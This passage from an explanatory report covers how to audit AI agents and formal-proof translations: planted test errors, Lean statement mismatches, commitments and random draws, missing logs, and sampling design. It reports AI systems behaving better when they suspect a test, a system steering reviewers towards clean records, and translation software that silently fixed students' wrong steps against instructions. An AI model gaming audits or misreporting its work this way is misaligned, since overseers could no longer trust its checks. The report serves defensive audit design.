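| A GPT-6 chat that saw only the rules and the record format | 24 of 26 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 10 |
| A Gemini agent that also wrote the program that created the cases | 25 of 39 | 12 of 39 | 3 of 16 |

The researchers built the first set themselves from GPT-6's descriptions. They ran the Gemini agent's program without reading it. The software missed none of the corrupted records in the first set but almost a third of those in the second. A company that had used only the first set would have been far too confident in the software. Neither figure can be used to estimate how often the software would miss errors in ordinary use, because the designers chose what to corrupt and nobody knows how common those faults are.

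The right verdict can be uncertain even for a planted error. Kadu and colleagues disputed 19 of the expected verdicts the Gemini agent had assigned. They kept the original labels in their results, which avoids improving the score after the fact but may count some correct decisions as mistakes.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions, with Haiku as the checker. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6%). When they also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9%), a difference that could be due to chance. In the ordinary runs, Haiku accepted seven of Sonnet's 47 real mistakes (15%). The numbers are small, but a higher rate is plausible because real mistakes tend to occur on questions that are hard for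 Sonnet, and those may be hard for Haiku too, whereas the planted errors covered every question.

The company can partly correct for this by having an experienced accountant rework a random sample of the answers its clerk has already checked. If the accountant finds ten real errors and the clerk had caught eight of them, the clerk's sensitivity to errors of this kind is roughly 80%. With only ten errors, the true figure could be far from that. The estimate will also be too high if the clerk and the accountant tend to overlook the same errors, because errors they both miss are not counted.

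## Who chooses the inputs and the items to audit

A clerk who makes no mistakes can still approve a wrong balance. The agent may have asked the database about another supplier. The agent's developer may have left the worst answers off the list she samples from. Or her check may confirm something slightly different from what the company wanted to know. More checks of the same kind won't fix these problems, because each check depends on the same bad choice.

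### A correct query about the wrong supplier

If the agent queries Brandt Logistics instead of Brandt Metals, a replay returns the same balance and a receipt confirms that the query ran, so neither detects the mistake. Judging by Gurram's experiment with swapped inputs, the agent probably won't notice it either. Even if 300 replays find no mismatch, the agent could have used the wrong supplier in all 10,000 answers.

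To catch this, the checker has to start from the question. She writes down which supplier, invoices and date it calls for, then opens the agent's query and compares. If she sees "Brandt Logistics" first, she may read the question as being about that firm.

The comparison works only if the question has one meaning. If the company buys from both firms, "what do we owe Brandt?" has two reasonable readings, and the checker has to guess which is meant, just as the agent did. When one reading of a claim could be true and another false, Eigner and colleagues' software runs both as separate claims and leaves the choice to a person. They tested this on the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is an exact value and true if it is rounded. Two of their three tools refuted the exact reading and proved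 the rounded one, while the third reached no conclusion on either. The invoice agent could likewise report both Brandt balances and let the clerk pick.

Splitting every vague question into its possible readings would give the clerk too many alternatives. When an ambiguity can't change the result, Eigner and colleagues use a published default rule to fix the reading before any tool runs, so that the software can't choose whichever reading is easiest to confirm.

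### One misreading in three tools

Checking a claim with several tools seems to protect against misreadings only if the tools don't all inherit the same one. Eigner and colleagues therefore require each tool's formulation to be written from the frozen claim, never translated from another tool's code. The software then turns each formulation back into a literal sentence. For the Brandt query, that might be "this adds up the unpaid invoices of Brandt Logistics", which a clerk could reject in seconds without knowing about databases.

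Eigner and colleagues admit that in their version one AI writes all the formulations, the literal sentences and the audit, so it can make the same misreading three times. Suppose it misreads 5% of claims. If the three misreadings were independent, all three formulations would be wrong for one claim in 8,000. If the AI always repeated its mistake, all three would be wrong for one claim in 20, and the tools would agree with each other every time. Eigner and colleagues suggest having a different model or a person repeat the audit on a sample. They haven't measured how many mismatches their framework finds, and their trial covered two claims and stopped before the audit stage.

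One of their proposed tests takes little work and doesn't require a real error. The auditor changes one detail of the claim that should affect the result, then runs the check again. If the check still passes, it didn't use that detail. Changing "Brandt Metals" to any other supplier in the clerk's question would expose a replay immediately, because the replay never reads the question. An auditor who did this before starting would know that d, the detection rate, is zero for wrong suppliers, and could skip 300 useless checks.

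### A valid proof of a different statement

Formal mathematics has the same problem, even though its checkers are among the most reliable. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. But it can check only what is written in its own formal language, so the mathematician's statement must first be translated, increasingly by an AI. According to Eigner and colleagues, about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release have Lean versions.

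A small change in translating a theorem into formal language can make it trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that certain functions have a highest point, meaning one point at least as high as all the others. A plausible formal version reverses the order, so that for every point there is some point at least as high. This is always true, because every point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a proof of this version, but the proof wouldn't establish that a highest point exists.

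Mismatches like this survive in otherwise finished work. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate 20 papers on mathematical optimisation, including the proofs, into Lean. Lean accepted all 20 projects with no gaps in the proofs. Four experts then compared the formal statements with the papers and found that 21 of 494 (4.3%) didn't match. The mismatches were concentrated in seven papers, the worst of which had six among its 24 statements. One problem is that the system may add assumptions to a statement after repeatedly failing to prove it. Some of these restore conditions that the paper takes for granted, which is fine, but others assume a key fact that the paper derives.

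Mismatches may not fall evenly on right and wrong arguments, which affects whether an average of 4.3% is tolerable. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small error that Lean couldn't accept, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the software removed the error by revising the step until it passed, despite an instruction to keep the student's meaning even when wrong. This pattern is especially bad for an audit, because the translation is least faithful for the incorrect steps that the audit is meant to find.

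In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report a similar repair by a current ChatGPT model. They gave the model a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, with a wrong proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model found the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a valid Lean proof. Lean's check therefore confirmed the theorem but not the original proof.

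Bastounis and colleagues found subtler differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and the formal proof may well establish the final theorem by a slightly different route. The Lean check supports only the claim that the theorem is true, not that the written argument is right, so how much the mismatch matters depends on which of these the reader wants to know.

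Software can help to compare statements, but its approval shouldn't be treated as proof that they match. *FaithSieve* (2026) evaluates mathematical proofs with the help of formal ones and uses an automatic filter to check statements. Two experts reviewed 135 statements and found that the filter had accepted 13 of the 20 that were unfaithful. Of all the statements it accepted, 89% were faithful, but most of the 135 were faithful to begin with.

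Human review misses mismatches too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated statements from 50 papers by hand and reviewed them. AI models then searched for mistakes and found errors in the translations for 11 papers. They also found that seven other papers had themselves left out a condition, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A second model can evidently catch mistakes that human review misses, though these results can't show how many mistakes both missed.

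Formal statements of problems with a single right answer can also be tested mechanically. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports that this test flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. The test catches statements that are too weak, but not precise statements of the wrong problem. The clerk could likewise submit both €41,300 and €43,100 as Brandt's balance, since a checking program that passes both isn't checking the balance.

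Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text. They show that the task is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Their proof concerns the worst case, and Bai and colleagues show that software can still translate most statements faithfully in practice. But the proof does mean that an auditor can't reduce q, the ideal false-pass probability, to zero for a translated claim by using better software. She has to measure how often translations fail by having people read a random sample of them.

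### Fixing the answers before the draw

The developer of the invoice agent wants the audit to go well, so the auditor has to consider what the developer could do if it controlled the sample. If the developer knew in advance which 300 questions she would check, it could have people answer those, and the agent would pass regardless of its error rate.

A less obvious trick is to redraw the sample without changing any answers. If 1% of the answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of containing no errors. Suppose the developer runs the random number generator in private, knows which answers are wrong, and shows the auditor only the sample with the fewest errors. The auditor's sample is then no longer random, even though each draw was. With ten draws, the developer has about a 40% chance of finding a sample with no errors, and with 60 draws about 95%.

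Both tricks fail if the parties do things in the right order:

1. At the end of March, the developer lists all the answers, with the questions and receipts, and sends the auditor a hash of the list.
2. The auditor and the developer obtain a random number that neither could have known before that moment.
3. A program they agreed on beforehand turns the number into 300 positions on the list. Anyone can run it again and get the same positions.
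4. The developer hands over the list, and the auditor confirms that it matches the hash before she checks the 300 answers.

The hash in the first step is a commitment, which binds the developer to the answers without revealing them, but only if outsiders can't guess what was hashed. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of auditors who vote on whether a piece of AI reasoning is sound, and it uses commitments to stop them from copying each other. Each auditor hashes the vote together with a secret random number, publishes the hash, and reveals the vote and the number after voting closes. Without the secret number, anyone could hash the words "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched. A hash of a single balance would have the same weakness, since an outsider could try every plausible amount.

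Huang and colleagues also penalise auditors who commit to a vote and then refuse to reveal it. Otherwise, an auditor who had changed their mind could stay silent.

The random number in the second step can come from any source that both sides trust and neither controls. Officials in Colorado roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to choose the ballots for their election audits. Public services called randomness beacons publish new random numbers on a fixed schedule. The auditor and the developer can also make a number themselves if each commits to a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and a formula combines them. The result is unpredictable if at least one of them chose at random. Whoever reveals second could calculate the result and then refuse to reveal, so a refusal has to count as failing the audit.

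The developer shouldn't choose the auditor either, since it might know which one is the most lenient. In Huang and colleagues' design, a cryptographic function picks the auditors at random and produces a proof that it did so correctly. An auditor's chance of selection rises with the money it has deposited, so a developer with enough money could deposit it under other names to get friendly auditors chosen more often. The protection depends on dishonest auditors remaining a limited share of the network.

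### Answers missing from the list

A hash can show that nobody has changed the list since the end of March, but not that the list was complete to begin with. If the logging software crashes whenever the agent gets stuck, the answers most likely to be wrong never get onto the list.

The damage is easy to bound. Let h be the share of all answers that are missing from the sampling frame, the list the auditor draws from. In the worst case, every missing answer is wrong, which contributes h to the error rate. The answers on the list make up the remaining share, 1 − h, and the audit shows that at most a share b of them are wrong. The overall error rate is therefore at most

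h + (1 − h)b.

With 300 clean audits and flawless checks, b is about 1%. If 100 of 10,000 answers are missing, the bound on the overall rate roughly doubles, to 1% + 99% × 1%, or about 2%.

| Share of answers missing, h | Bound after 300 clean audits | Bound after 3,000 clean audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 5.1% |

When many answers are missing from the list, doing ten times as many audits barely lowers the upper bound on the error rate, because the bound can never fall below h, the share of answers that are missing. The missing answers may be no worse than the others. If a random disk fault deleted them from the log, the true error rate is probably about the same as the rate on the list. But the auditor would have to know why they are missing before she could rely on that.

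Financial auditors routinely face this problem, because the company they audit also supplies the records. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates audits of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence requires auditors who rely on information produced by the company to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls for ensuring that it is. They must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

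The PCAOB's standard on sampling adds that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. Every debt in a company's books may be correct even if the company left others out. The auditor should instead sample from a source that includes the omitted items, such as payments the company made after the end of the year, and check whether the corresponding debts were on the books.

For the invoice agent, such a source could be the clerks' own messages, provided that the company's mail or chat system stores them and the agent's developer can't edit them. The auditor draws 300 questions from the messages and looks for each one in the agent's log. If all 300 are there, she can be 95% confident that less than 1% are missing. This conclusion and the bound from 300 clean audits each have a 5% chance of error, so if she wants 95% confidence in both together, she can hold each one to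 97.5%. Each bound then rises to about 1.2%, and the bound on the overall error rate is about 2.4%.

She can do better by using the clerks' messages as the sampling frame from the start. She draws 300 questions, checks the agent's answer to each, and counts any question without a logged answer as an error, as the Irish standard requires for items with missing papers. If she finds no errors, the 1% bound covers all the questions in the messages, and she needs no separate estimate of h.

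The PCAOB's alternative, testing the controls, would mean testing the logging software. The auditor could send questions through the ordinary channel, including some that make the agent time out or return an error, and check whether they all appear in the log. This is quicker, but it shows only how the software behaves in the situations she thought to test.

### Random questions mixed with follow-ups

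An organiser reviewing a conference schedule should follow up on suspicious entries, such as one speaker appearing in two sessions on the same morning, even if the random draw picked a different requirement. But when questions are prompted by the conversation, the chance that they expose a conflict is unknown, and a clever AI system could steer the organiser towards the parts of the schedule that are fine.

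Zhang and colleagues propose mixing the two. Before each round, the organiser fixes a probability λ of drawing a requirement at random from the complete list. Otherwise, she asks whatever she likes. Suppose a random draw exposes a bad schedule with probability at least ρ if she checks it correctly. Even if her own questions never catch anything, a round then exposes a bad schedule with probability at least λρ, so q is 1 − λρ. Allowing for the organiser's mistakes, the detection rate is

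d = cλρ.

In their example, one question in five is random, the list has 100 requirements, and the organiser carries out nine checks in ten correctly. This gives d = 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0018. To keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, she needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9982,

which comes to 1,663 passed checks. After 20 passes, which is all that Zhang and colleagues allow her time for, the evidence value has risen from 1 to only 1.04, and she needs it to reach 20.

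If every question were random, she would need 332 passes. The mixed review needs about five times as many, or roughly 1,660, because her own questions add nothing to the guarantee and only one round in five counts toward it. Her questions may still be the most useful part of the review, since they are good for finding errors and a single follow-up that finds a conflict settles the matter.

Mixing takes far fewer checks when each random check is strong. For a matrix product, a random check exposes an error at least half the time. With the same mix and the same error-prone checker, d is 0.09, and 32 passed checks are enough, compared with six if all are random. A reviewer who wants to follow hunches should therefore look for a stronger random check first.

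The proof assumes that the AI system sees each question but not whether it was drawn at random. The organiser should therefore keep secret which questions are random and word them the same way as the questions she asks on a hunch. If the system could tell them apart, it might present the records clearly when she is following a hunch and confusingly when the question is random. That would lower c for the random questions, which the proof relies on.

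The same trade-off applies to a monthly sample. Suppose the auditor has time for 300 checks, chooses 240 answers that look suspicious, and draws 60 at random. If she finds no errors, the 60 random checks bound the error rate at 4.9%, compared with 1% for 300 random ones. The looser bound may be worth accepting if she is good at picking out wrong answers, but she can't claim the 1% bound as well.

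### When the audited questions differ from ordinary ones

The accountants' planted questions may be clearer than the clerks' own. If 20% of the clerks' questions use abbreviations or nicknames and none of the planted ones do, then by the formula for missing answers, correct answers to 300 planted questions bound the overall error rate at about 21%, not 1%. The accountants could avoid this by copying the wording of real questions chosen at random from the clerks' messages.

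Realistic wording doesn't help if the agent can still recognise a test. Since 2025, AI developers and outside evaluators have reported that models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. In some experiments, models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. These findings mostly concern deliberate misbehaviour, and it's unclear whether an agent would look up supplier numbers more carefully because it suspected a test. A model may also recognise a test without writing that down, so counting such remarks doesn't show how often models recognise tests.

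In a simple model, the agent recognises a share r of the planted questions, always answers those correctly, and treats the rest like ordinary ones. Only a share 1 − r of the audits can then reveal an error, so the detection rate falls from d to d(1 − r). If the agent recognises half of the questions, 300 clean results bound the error rate at 2%. If it recognises nine in ten, the bound is about 10%, and if it recognises all of them, there is no bound. IMMACULATE avoids this problem by assuming that the server can't tell the auditor's requests from those of other customers.

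An auditor can partly test that assumption by mixing planted and ordinary questions and asking another model, or a person, to sort them. If they do better than chance, the agent may also be able to tell the questions apart. The auditor can then look for what gave the planted ones away, such as suppliers that don't exist or messages that all arrive at midnight. If they do no better than chance, that is weaker evidence that the agent can't tell, because it may notice something they missed.

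Sampling ordinary answers after the agent has given them is safer than planting questions, which the agent might recognise. When the clerk asked about Brandt on 31 March, no one had decided whether an auditor would look at the answer, so the agent could not tell whether it would be audited. This is another reason to make the answers final before the draw, and it may justify the extra work of finding the right answers to real questions.

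The protection covers only the period from which the auditor samples. If the developer knows that she audits only March, it could run a more expensive and careful model that month. The company could prevent this by having the developer commit to its list of answers every month, and by drawing the audited months at random after the year ends.
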